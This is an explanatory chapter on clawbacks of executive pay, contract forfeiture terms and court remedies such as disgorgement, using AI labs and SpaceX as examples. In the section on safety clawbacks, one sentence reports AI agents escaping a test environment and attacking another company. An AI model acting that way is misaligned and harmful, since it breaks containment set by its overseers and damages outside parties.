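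Molo planned to ask for permission to appeal before the court dealt with Musk's remaining claims. Swift (2026) reports in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that by May 26 his team was preparing both the appeal and a possible second phase of the case, about competition law. OpenAI has counterclaims in that phase, including one for unfair competition. If the Ninth Circuit revived the claims about the charity, Musk would still have to prove that his gifts created a trust and that OpenAI's leaders breached it. To recover Brockman's gains, Musk's side would also need a calculation it never made: how much of Brockman's $30 billion stake came from the breach and how much he had fairly earned.

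## Clawbacks of pay and shares

A clawback is a rule or contract term that requires people to return pay or shares they have already received. It can be much simpler to use than a lawsuit like Musk's because it sets out in advance what triggers repayment and how much the person owes.

Two federal rules require clawbacks, but only after a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Private contracts can set almost any trigger for a clawback.

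| | Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | SEC Rule 10D-1 | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A restatement that results from misconduct | A restatement, even after an innocent mistake | Whatever the contract names, such as misconduct or joining a rival |
| People | Chief executive and finance chief | Current and former executive officers | Anyone who agreed to the terms |
| Period | 12 months after the company first publishes the wrong accounts | The three financial years before the company has to restate | Set by the contract |
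| Amount | All bonuses and share-based pay, plus profits from selling the company's shares | Pay above what the correct figures would have earned | Set by the contract |
| Enforcer | The SEC | The company, which risks delisting if it doesn't act | The company |

### Section 304 and misconduct

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 304 lets the SEC recover pay from a chief executive when misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, even if the misconduct was someone else's. In 2009 the SEC sued Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, for more than $4 million, without accusing him of taking part in the fraud that had inflated the company's profits. He settled for $2.8 million in 2011. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court agreed with the SEC that section 304 doesn't require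 misconduct by the chief executive.

This gives honest leaders a strong reason to watch their accountants. It can also cost an innocent person a whole bonus when the error affected only a small part of it. Shareholders can't sue under section 304, although the money goes to their company.

Section 304 covers profits from share sales, so it can apply to founder stock. Anthropic published its accounts on October 26, 2026, and Dario Amodei sold about $280 million of stock in the IPO the next month. Nothing suggests that the accounts were wrong. But if Anthropic had to restate them because of misconduct, he could owe nearly all of the $280 million, since founders pay almost nothing for their stock. The other six founders received about $1.7 billion between them and would owe nothing under section 304, because none of them is chief executive or finance chief.

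For the same reason, Section 304 does not cover company presidents such as Daniela Amodei at Anthropic, Gwynne Shotwell at SpaceX and Greg Brockman at OpenAI. It probably does not cover OpenAI's chief executive and finance chief yet either. Section 304 starts to apply when a company publicly files to sell shares, and OpenAI has submitted only a confidential draft.

### Rule 10D-1 and the exchanges

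Congress ordered a broader rule in 2010, and the SEC adopted it in 2022 as Rule 10D-1, which works through the stock exchanges. Listed companies had to adopt a clawback policy by December 1, 2023 or risk delisting, and their boards have little discretion over whether to recover the money, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Approves NYSE and Nasdaq Listing Standards*. A board can decline to pursue the money mainly when outside lawyers and advisers would cost more than the company would get back.

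Suppose a lab promises its finance chief a $5 million bonus if annual revenue reaches $50 billion, plus $1 million for each additional $1 billion. It reports $54 billion and pays her $9 million. Two years later it discovers that it counted $3 billion from a long contract too early, so the correct revenue was $51 billion.

bonus paid = $5 million + 4 × $1 million = $9 million

correct bonus = $5 million + 1 × $1 million = $6 million

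She must return $3 million, even if someone else made the mistake. If she paid 45% tax on the bonus, she kept only $1.65 million of the excess, but she still owes the full $3 million and has to seek any tax relief separately. If the error resulted from misconduct and she received the bonus within 12 months after the company published the wrong accounts, the SEC could use section 304 to recover all $9 million.

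Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, has an award that fits Rule 10D-1 closely. According to SpaceX, he earns 371,125 options for each $10 billion of adjusted operating profit between 2025 and 2029. He earned none for 2025. The options have an exercise price of $19.40, so each batch is worth about $42.9 million at the $135 offer price. If SpaceX reported a total of $10.2 billion and later corrected it to $9.8 billion, he would have to give up a whole batch over an error of 4%.

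Recovering pay from people who did nothing wrong is controversial. According to National Law Review, a panellist at the SEC's 2025 discussion of executive pay called the rules "a trainwreck waiting to happen" and imagined a blameless executive who resigns and fights the company instead of paying. That could well happen, but it is a better reason to hold bonuses back for a few years than to drop the rule. The executive in the example never earned the extra $3 million, and shareholders bear the cost of the mistake if she keeps it.

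### Pay and shares outside Rule 10D-1

Rule 10D-1 covers only pay that depends at least partly on a financial measure, such as revenue, profit or the share price. It doesn't cover salary, shares that vest with time, or anything people received before the company listed. It also doesn't cover founder stock, because founders bought it rather than earning it by meeting a target.

These exclusions cover most of the wealth at the listed labs. The Amodeis' 2026 stock grants vest through continued service after a listing, which is an event, not a financial measure. Shotwell's 2025 pay of $85.8 million consisted of salary, shares and options that vest with time, and $30,095 of home security. None of it depended on SpaceX's accounts, so SpaceX couldn't recover any of it under Rule 10D-1 after a restatement. Section 304 doesn't cover her either, so she could keep all of it even after a fraud, unless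 she took part in it or a contract allowed SpaceX to take the pay back.

Musk's performance awards do depend on a financial measure, because they are tied to SpaceX's market value, which comes from its share price. If wrong accounts had pushed the price up, SpaceX would have to estimate by how much, which is hard with a volatile stock. SpaceX shares reached $225.64 on June 16, 67% above the offer price, and fell more than 20% within a week without any restatement (National Law Review, 2026).

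The three-year period can also run out before an executive receives the shares, because Rule 10D-1 treats pay as received in the year the company reaches the financial target, even if other conditions delay the shares. At its peak in June 2026, SpaceX's market value was above the first five targets in Musk's Mars award. If that counts as reaching them, a restatement in 2030 or later would come too late to affect those shares. Musk may not receive them until decades later, because SpaceX must also have a million people living on Mars.

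### The companies' policies

Before its listing, SpaceX said it would adopt a clawback policy that complies with the Nasdaq rules. Its general share plan also makes awards "subject to recoupment in accordance with any clawback policy that we adopt". The board could therefore write a stricter policy for future awards, but changing an existing award to its holder's disadvantage requires the holder's consent. Musk's 1.3 billion restricted shares can't come from this plan, which allows only about 366 million shares in total.

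Anthropic's IPO exhibits include its share plans and severance terms, but Rijo lists no separate clawback policy among them. That isn't a sign that Anthropic lacks one, because companies normally publish the policy with their annual report, and the first annual reports from Anthropic and SpaceX are due in early 2027. Rule 10D-1 has applied to Anthropic since it listed in November, but doesn't apply to OpenAI, which isn't listed.

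The SEC may loosen these rules. In August, Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) named clawbacks among the areas the SEC might reconsider. The proposal that followed in November would change how companies report on clawbacks, but the SEC did not list Rule 10D-1 itself among the rules to amend.

An exchange would also be reluctant to penalize SpaceX by delisting it, because that would hurt public shareholders more than it would hurt an executive who refused to repay. Few shareholders could bring a derivative suit to make SpaceX's board collect the money, because doing so would require a 3% stake in the company.

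### Forfeiture, repurchase and misconduct clauses

Contracts can cover what the federal rules leave out. A forfeiture clause makes a person lose shares or options, usually ones that haven't vested. A repurchase right lets the company buy shares back at a set price, which may be far below their value. A misconduct clause lets the company cancel or reclaim pay after conduct specified in the contract.

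McDonald's used such terms successfully against Steve Easterbrook. It dismissed him as chief executive in 2019 over a relationship with an employee, but let him keep his severance package. It later sued him after finding evidence that he had hidden other relationships. In December 2021 he returned cash and shares worth more than $105 million. The company's accounts were correct, so neither federal rule would have recovered anything.

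The same kind of clause can be harsh on ordinary staff. In March 2024 TechCrunch reported that SpaceX could buy back the shares of people it dismissed for cause for nothing, and could bar people from its tender offers if it decided they had acted dishonestly. At a private company, exclusion from tender offers can make shares almost impossible to sell. The threat weakened when SpaceX listed, because holders can now sell shares on the market.

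These terms bind only people who agree to them. A company can write a misconduct clause into next year's stock grant, but it can't add one to shares a founder has owned outright for five years unless the founder consents. Investors have the best chance of getting that consent while a young lab still needs their money. Anthropic's founders now control the general shareholder vote and have little reason to consent.

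### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used the threat of losing vested equity to keep former employees quiet. On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

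Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that his signature was on April 2023 documents that gave the company holding employees' equity broad powers to cancel their stakes. The signature shows that he approved the powers behind the threat, but it doesn't prove that he knew about the provision, because executives sign many long documents without reading every clause.

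On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. In June it said that former staff could take part in tender offers on the same terms as current staff, which removed another way to punish critics.

The clause probably discouraged former staff from speaking out, even if OpenAI never cancelled any units. Someone with $1.7 million at stake gains nothing financially from warning the public about a dangerous model, and the secrecy made it hard for outsiders to know why former staff said so little.

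Anthropic also put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in July 2024 that the company had stopped doing this and would not enforce the old terms against people who raised safety concerns. Unlike OpenAI's exit papers, these terms are not known to have threatened shares that people already owned. Since 2026, a California law, SB 53, has barred large AI developers from using contracts to stop staff who work on safety risks from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

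### The votes Anthropic's staff can lose

Rijo reports that Anthropic employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares. They lose no money, but they lose a vote that the founders would need to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The rule is reasonable because a competitor's staff shouldn't help decide how Anthropic is governed. But the rule could also take the vote away from a researcher who leaves in protest and joins another lab. The effect depends on how broadly Anthropic defines a competitor, because many of the companies that hire AI researchers build their own models.

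A similar clause that took away valuable stock would be much more powerful, and its legality would depend on the state. In a 2024 case involving the car-parts company LKQ, the Delaware Supreme Court held that courts should generally enforce terms under which employees forfeit share awards by joining a competitor. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has much stricter limits on contracts that penalise people for changing jobs. Losing a Class E vote is unlikely to stop anyone from taking a job, so it raises less concern in either state.

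### How often clawbacks recover money

Clawbacks under section 304 have been rare. The US Government Accountability Office counted 1,390 announcements of restatements between July 2002 and September 2005. Most restatements involve no misconduct, so the SEC could not have used section 304 in most of those cases. Still, the SEC did not reach its first settlement with an individual under the section until December 2007, more than five years after it became law. In that settlement, William McGuire, the former chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealth, agreed to return about $448 million in a case over backdated stock options.

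Under Rule 10D-1, companies must disclose whether a restatement required them to work out if executives had received too much pay. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) reports that the share of companies flagging such an analysis rose from 18% to 38% on a full-year basis. The increase is evidence that companies are checking more often, but it doesn't show that they are recovering more money, because an analysis often finds that the corrected figure had no effect on anyone's bonus.

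Boards have recovered larger sums after scandals. Wells Fargo took back or cancelled about $136 million in pay from two leaders, John Stumpf and Carrie Tolstedt, after staff opened accounts customers had not asked for. Much of that was stock and options the bank still controlled. Cancelling these is far easier than recovering cash someone has spent.

Clawbacks could also be useful if they deter false accounting, even when nobody repays anything. In a 2015 paper, Lilian Chan and three colleagues studied companies that had adopted clawbacks voluntarily. These companies manipulated their accounting less afterwards, but they cut spending more, including on research, to raise reported profits. That would be worrying at an AI lab, where an executive who can't safely exaggerate revenue could reach the same profit target by cutting safety testing. A clawback for restatements wouldn't apply, because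 the accounts would be correct.

### Clawbacks for safety failures

A company could instead follow the model of banks and make its leaders forfeit pay after a serious safety failure. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators made banks hold back at least 40% of large bonuses, for up to seven years for the most senior managers. Banks could cancel the unpaid part, or reclaim what they had paid, after misconduct or a serious failure of risk management. In 2023 a regulator found that Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, had approved a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays then cancelled £17.8 million of his awards, which it didn't have to recover from him because it hadn't yet paid them.

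The amount a lab would need to hold back depends on how likely the failure is:

amount at risk = executive's expected gain ÷ chance of forfeiting it

In the earlier example, a chief executive who owned 2% of a $1 trillion lab expected to gain $200 million from releasing a model three months early, despite an extra 1% chance of disaster. To cancel that gain, she would need to risk losing another $20 billion. That amount couldn't be held in lab shares, because the same disaster would make them worthless. If the danger were instead a 20% chance of a serious incident that the lab would survive, holding back $1 billion would be enough.

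Safety clawbacks therefore work better for fairly likely, survivable failures than for rare catastrophes. Holding back cash also works better than holding back shares. The Squam Lake Group of financial economists recommended that banks defer a fixed dollar amount, which managers would lose if the bank got into serious trouble. Deferred shares would give managers a further reason to take risks, because a successful gamble would raise the shares' value.

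The sums would also have to be large. A 2% fall in Anthropic's share price would matter more to Dario Amodei than losing his whole 2026 stock grant. A safety clawback could influence a hired executive with little other stock, but it wouldn't have much effect on a founder unless it covered shares the founder already owns.

The trigger is also hard to define. A restatement is a formal event with a date and corrected figures, whereas people can disagree for years about whether an incident was serious and who caused it. If an AI agent escapes a test environment and attacks another company, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, the cause could be a rushed decision by the chief executive, a careless engineer or a weakness that nobody could reasonably have found. If leaders lost their pay whatever the cause, able people might demand higher salaries or move to a lab without the rule. British regulators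 shortened their deferral periods in 2025, partly because banks there were competing for staff with banks abroad.

A more serious danger is that leaders would hide failures. In a 2015 experiment with finance executives, Jonathan Pyzoha found that those with more incentive pay exposed to a clawback were less willing to accept a restatement, especially when the auditor was weaker. A lab's leaders can conceal problems more easily, because they decide which tests to run and often learn of incidents before anyone outside. If every reported incident cost them money, they would have a reason to look less carefully for problems.

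A narrower trigger would avoid much of this problem. A lab could reclaim pay when an executive conceals an incident, misleads the board about test results or releases a model without running tests the company had promised. An executive who promptly reported an unexpected failure would keep their pay. This clause would not penalise every reckless decision, but the company could prove a breach from emails and test records without establishing who caused an accident.

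Who enforces the clause matters as much as its wording. A chief executive with the power to cancel shares for "safety misconduct" could use it against an employee who spoke to a regulator, much as OpenAI threatened its critics in its exit papers. Anthropic could give the decision to the directors its trust elects, and OpenAI could give it to its nonprofit's safety committee. SpaceX has no comparable body, because Musk can remove any director who rules against him.

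## Which gains can be taken back and how they are measured

Without a clawback clause, a judge must decide how much a disloyal executive has to repay, and the amount depends heavily on which remedy the company requests.

### One contract and four remedies

Suppose an executive at a lab owns 25% of a company that makes computing equipment, a stake worth $50 million. She hides the stake and persuades the lab to pay the company $120 million for equipment that a rival would have sold for $100 million. Her stake is worth $250 million soon after the deal and $400 million by the time of the trial.

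Damages cover the lab's loss. The lab overpaid by $20 million, so she owes it $20 million plus interest. Not counting the interest, she is still $330 million richer after paying than when she started.

Disgorgement takes her gain instead. The lab could claim at most $200 million if the court values her stake soon after the deal, or $350 million if it uses the value at trial. The court will subtract any growth that the breach didn't cause.

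A lab can ask for disgorgement even if it lost nothing. In a 1996 Delaware Supreme Court case, two controlling stockholders had breached their duty of loyalty over a company deal they could lawfully have blocked. The company couldn't claim damages for losing the deal, but the stockholders still had to give up any benefit they had gained from the breach. *Duty of Loyalty* (2024) describes a later Delaware ruling that disloyal directors can owe money even if the harm to the company is too speculative to prove.

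Rescission undoes the contract. The lab returns the equipment and the supplier refunds the $120 million, which leaves the lab $20 million better off if the equipment is still worth $100 million. The executive pays nothing directly because she wasn't a party to the contract. A court may refuse rescission if the lab has worn out the equipment or the supplier knew nothing about her conflict. In its ruling on Musk's Tesla pay, the Delaware Supreme Court listed taxes, accounting and the passage of time as other obstacles. If it is too late to undo a deal that deserves to be undone, a court can award "rescissory damages", money meant to approximate the same result.

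A constructive trust treats property that the executive obtained through the breach as the lab's own. It fits this example badly because she owned her shares before she did anything wrong. If she had instead bought them for $50 million because she knew the contract was coming, the lab would have a strong claim to the whole stake, much as Loft had to Guth's Pepsi shares. The lab would receive shares worth $400 million and would normally have to refund her $50 million.

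| Remedy | What the court looks at | Most the lab could gain | Who pays the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | The lab's loss | $20 million plus interest | The executive |
| Disgorgement | The executive's gain from the breach | $200 million soon after the deal, or $350 million at trial | The executive |
| Rescission | What each side handed over | $20 million, if the equipment has kept its value | The supplier |
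| Constructive trust | Property obtained through the breach | $350 million, if she bought the shares because of the contract | The executive, in shares |

The lab receives the money in all four cases, even if a shareholder brought the suit. It can't recover the same money twice by combining remedies.

*A Theory of Corporate Remedies* (2026) ranks the remedies courts should consider at companies without a controlling shareholder: injunctions and similar orders first, then disgorgement, damages for the company's loss, and finally rescissory damages. The ranking is meant to avoid remedies that depend on uncertain evidence. It makes sense when an executive has taken a cash bonus, because the size of the bonus is known. In the equipment example, though, the lab's loss is much easier to measure than the executive's gain. A court can work out the loss from a rival's price, but to measure the gain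 it must determine why her shares went up.

### How much of the gain came from the breach

American judges often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, a summary of the law written by judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 51, a disloyal executive must give up the net profit attributable to the wrong. The company has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of that profit. The executive can then try to show that the true figure is lower, and any remaining doubt counts against her.

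The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) describes a 1936 case from Kentucky. A man ran a cave as a tourist attraction, but about a third of it lay under his neighbour's land. The court gave the neighbour a third of the profits, although he had lost nothing and couldn't reach the cave from his own property.

It is harder to divide up the growth in a company's value. Suppose shares in similar companies rose 60% over the same period, which would account for $30 million of the executive's $200 million gain. A successful new product accounts for another $70 million, and the lab's contract for the remaining $100 million. She also spent $10 million of her own money helping the supplier fill the order, which a court would normally deduct as a legitimate expense:

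gain from the breach = $200 million − $30 million − $70 million − $10 million = $90 million

She couldn't deduct a bribe she had paid someone to keep quiet about her stake.

Real evidence is rarely this clear. If the supplier's shares trade on a stock exchange, an expert can compare their price change with that of competitors' shares on the day the supplier announced the contract. A private company such as Helion has no daily share price, and its valuation may change only when it raises money, so the effect of one contract is much harder to isolate.

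The executive could also argue that the breach earned her only $5 million. If the supplier made the best equipment, an honest executive might have chosen it too, at a fair price. On that view, her only improper gain was her 25% share of the $20 million overpayment.

Britain's Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 2025. Three people took for themselves a business opportunity their employer had appointed them to pursue, and earned around $170 million, according to Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025). *Accounting for Profits* (2025) explains that they couldn't keep the money by arguing that they would have made it anyway. But the courts let them keep 25% for their work, which left about $128 million to repay. One judge thought people who deliberately breach their duties shouldn't ordinarily get such an allowance.

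American courts have more freedom than British courts to consider what would have happened without the breach. Section 51 lets a judge adjust for causation and fairness, and Delaware requires the plaintiff to prove a sufficient link between the breach and the remedy. The British rule is strict but reasonable when an executive hid her interest, because she could have protected herself by disclosing it and getting the company's consent.

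Plaintiffs can also claim too much by ignoring the defendant's costs. In 2014 a California appeals court overturned an award of about $7.1 million against investors who had helped three insiders betray their company. The award was based on the $5.8 million for which the investors had agreed to sell their shares, plus interest. It did not subtract the $2.3 million they had apparently paid for the shares or the $2.5 million of the sale price that they never collected, which left an actual gain of about $1 million. The court ordered a new trial on the amount, but it agreed that people who knowingly help with a breach may have to give up their own profits. In the equipment example, the lab could therefore also pursue the supplier if the supplier knew what the executive was doing.

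### The valuation date and unsold shares

The $90 million gain in the example was 36% of the executive's stake when the stake was worth $250 million. A court award of 36% of the stake's value at trial would give the lab $144 million if the stake was then worth $400 million, but only $14.4 million if it had fallen to $40 million. In the second case, an award fixed at $90 million would be more than twice what her shares were worth.

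A plaintiff who could always choose the most favourable valuation date would benefit from every rise in the price without bearing the risk of a fall. But an early date lets the wrongdoer keep all the later growth, as does the repayment formula for excess benefits in charity tax law.

A later date is easiest to justify when the wrongdoer took something the victim would probably have kept. In a case before the Delaware Court of Chancery (2022), Robert Maginn had secretly taken warrants (rights to buy shares) that could have gone to an investment company he owed duties to. He used them to buy shares in the software company Jenzabar and said nothing for years while the shares grew in value. The court awarded rescissory damages. The lab in the equipment example has a weaker claim to later growth, because it would never have owned the supplier's shares.

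Unsold shares are another problem because the executive may have no cash and nobody knows what the shares will eventually sell for. A Delaware court faced this in a case about former officers of Encompass, a home healthcare company, who had worked with two private equity firms to build a competitor, VitalCaring. The plaintiffs wanted $462 million, but Will (2025), in *Enhabit, Inc. et al. v. Nautic Partners IX, L.P. et al*, rejected that figure because it relied on old forecasts that VitalCaring had badly missed. VitalCaring had yet to make a profit, according to Axios' *Judge says two private equity firms enabled "egregious" behavior* (2024), so the firms had no profits to hand over.

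The judge gave the plaintiffs 43% of future proceeds through a constructive trust. She had considered letting the firms recover their whole investment before the plaintiffs got anything, but the firms would then have had no financial reason to make the business worth more than they had put in. Suppose they had invested $100 million. Under the rejected plan, they would have received $100 million whether they sold the business for $100 million or $150 million. Under the judge's plan, they would receive $57 million from the lower price and $85.5 million from the higher one.

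Will later clarified that the plaintiffs share only in the money VitalCaring pays out to investors, and that the company can reinvest its earnings first. This gives a struggling business a chance to grow, but the plaintiffs may wait years for their money. A similar order could work for an executive's stake in a private AI supplier, because the lab would share in a later sale and no one would have to guess the price today.

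### What the SEC can recover

The SEC can also ask a court for disgorgement, but only for violations of securities law. In 2020 the US Supreme Court limited this remedy in a case involving Charles Liu and Xin Wang. The American Law Institute's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Restitution Third* reports that they had raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors and broken the terms of the offering. The Court held that disgorgement can't exceed the wrongdoer's net profits, after legitimate business expenses, and must be for the victims, as the American Bar Association's *Liu v. SEC* explains.

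Defendants then argued that an investor who hadn't lost money couldn't be a victim. Appeals courts disagreed until June 4, 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the SEC doesn't need to prove that investors lost money to recover a defendant's gains. The case involved Ongkaruck Sripetch, who had taken part in schemes involving at least 20 companies with very cheap shares. In some, he and his partners bought shares, promoted them to push up the price and then sold. The SEC sought more than $4.1 million from him.

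The Supreme Court left open whether the SEC may now keep disgorged profits for the government. Congress gave the agency a new disgorgement power after the Liu ruling, and the SEC argues that it no longer has to connect the profits to particular victims. Justice Clarence Thomas would give defendants the right to a jury trial.

The ruling helps the SEC, but it wouldn't necessarily help the lab in the equipment example. The bad contract harmed the lab, but overpaying a supplier isn't by itself a breach of securities law. The SEC might have a case if the executive hid the deal from the lab's investors, but it could recover only what she gained from misleading them. If she sold lab shares for $102 million that would have sold for $100 million had investors known the truth, that gain would be $2 million. The money would normally go to the investors who bought at the inflated price. The lab would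 still have to sue separately over the contract.

### Proving a breach and recovering a dollar

A plaintiff can prove disloyalty and still recover almost nothing, because a court needs evidence to support an amount. Richard Tornetta received only $1 in his suit over Musk's Tesla pay for this reason. The Delaware Supreme Court compared his case to an earlier one, Ravenswood, in which officers had received stock options through a breach of loyalty. The Ravenswood court couldn't undo the deal because the company couldn't afford to refund what the officers had paid for the options. The plaintiff had offered no evidence for any other award, so the judge awarded $1.

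Disgorgement doesn't require a court to put both sides back where they started, so it would have avoided one of Tornetta's problems. In another Delaware case, a company president had to give up an entire $3 million bonus, and the court didn't ask whether that restored his earlier position. Tornetta didn't seek disgorgement, and even if he had, Musk could have argued that he had earned a large part of the award.

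Courts sometimes make a wrongdoer pay legal fees when the harm is hard to measure. *Chancery Grants Partial Fee Shifting for Breach of Fiduciary Duty and Spoliation* (2025) describes one such ruling, which awarded part of the fees in a case about unlawful competition. A plaintiff is safest giving the court several figures. In the equipment example, the lab could ask for $144 million, then $90 million, then the $20 million it overpaid.

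### Collecting the money

Winning a judgment doesn't guarantee that the executive will pay it. Delaware lets a company pay many of its leaders' legal costs, but in a derivative suit the company can't reimburse them for a judgment or settlement, because it would be paying itself. It can pay an executive's lawyers during the case if she promises to return the money if she turns out not to be entitled to it. By the time that is decided, she may have spent tens of millions of dollars of the company's money, which it then has to recover too.

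Insurance can cover amounts that the company can't. Policies for directors and officers usually exclude illegal personal profits, but many apply the exclusion only after a final court ruling, which gives both sides a reason to settle. If the lab accepted $40 million from insurers for its $90 million claim, the executive could pay nothing, admit nothing and keep her gain. The lab would also have helped fund the settlement through its premiums. Clawbacks under Rule 10D-1 are stricter, because the company can't reimburse executives for the pay they return or buy them insurance against losing it.

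Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006) found only 13 cases since 1980 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets. Outside directors are less likely than executives to have profited from a bad deal, so this count understates the risk to someone who took money, but it shows how thoroughly insurance and settlements can protect individuals.

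Shares that an executive has pledged as collateral for a loan may not be available to the lab either. A lender that knew nothing about the breach will usually get its money back first. If she had borrowed $150 million against her shares and their value then fell to $180 million, only $30 million would be left for the lab's $90 million claim.

Moving assets abroad can slow collection further, because the lab may have to persuade a foreign court to enforce an American judgment. Shares in a Delaware corporation can be easier to reach than cash, because Delaware treats them as located in the state even if the owner lives elsewhere. A claim to specific property also helps before trial. In 1999 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's unrelated assets in an ordinary suit for money, but it left them more freedom to freeze assets when the plaintiff claims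 the property itself.

Giving shares to charity doesn't always protect them from recovery. If the donor obtained the shares through a breach, the charity may have to return them because it paid nothing for them, though it may have a defence if it spent the proceeds in good faith. If the donor acquired the shares honestly, the lab would usually have to show that the donor gave them away to avoid paying, or that the gift left the donor unable to pay their debts. These rules could matter for founders who give away most of their wealth, but a founder who keeps billions of dollars can still pay a large judgment.

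A settlement can also end claims that nobody has investigated. Defendants in a derivative suit usually want a release that covers everything connected with the same events, and once a court approves it, other shareholders can't sue over those events. If the lab settled for $40 million before anyone discovered a second contract, its ability to recover the gains from that contract could depend on the wording of the release. A private release normally doesn't stop the SEC, the IRS or a state attorney general from bringing their own cases.

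### Why courts rarely take a whole fortune

Disgorgement is supposed to remove a wrongful profit without adding a penalty. In the equipment example, taking the executive's entire $400 million stake would also take the $50 million she started with and all the growth from honest business. The usual rules for disgorgement don't allow that, because it would punish her.

Courts also have reason to take less when part of a gain came from honest work. The Delaware Supreme Court noted a 1997 case in which disloyal managers lost their improper profits but received reasonable pay for 11 years of work. A founder's stake may reflect decades of work by the founder and thousands of employees, so a single unfair contract would seldom justify taking all of it. Courts have more reason to take the whole stake if the founder obtained it through a breach. If only a quarter of a founder's shares came from an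 unfair grant, a court could take that quarter, including its later growth, and leave the rest.

Having to repay only the profit may not deter people who expect to get away with the breach. If the executive had a one in four chance of having to repay her $90 million, she would still keep $67.5 million on average. The lab can strengthen the deterrent by dismissing her, and by cancelling her unvested shares if her contract allows it.
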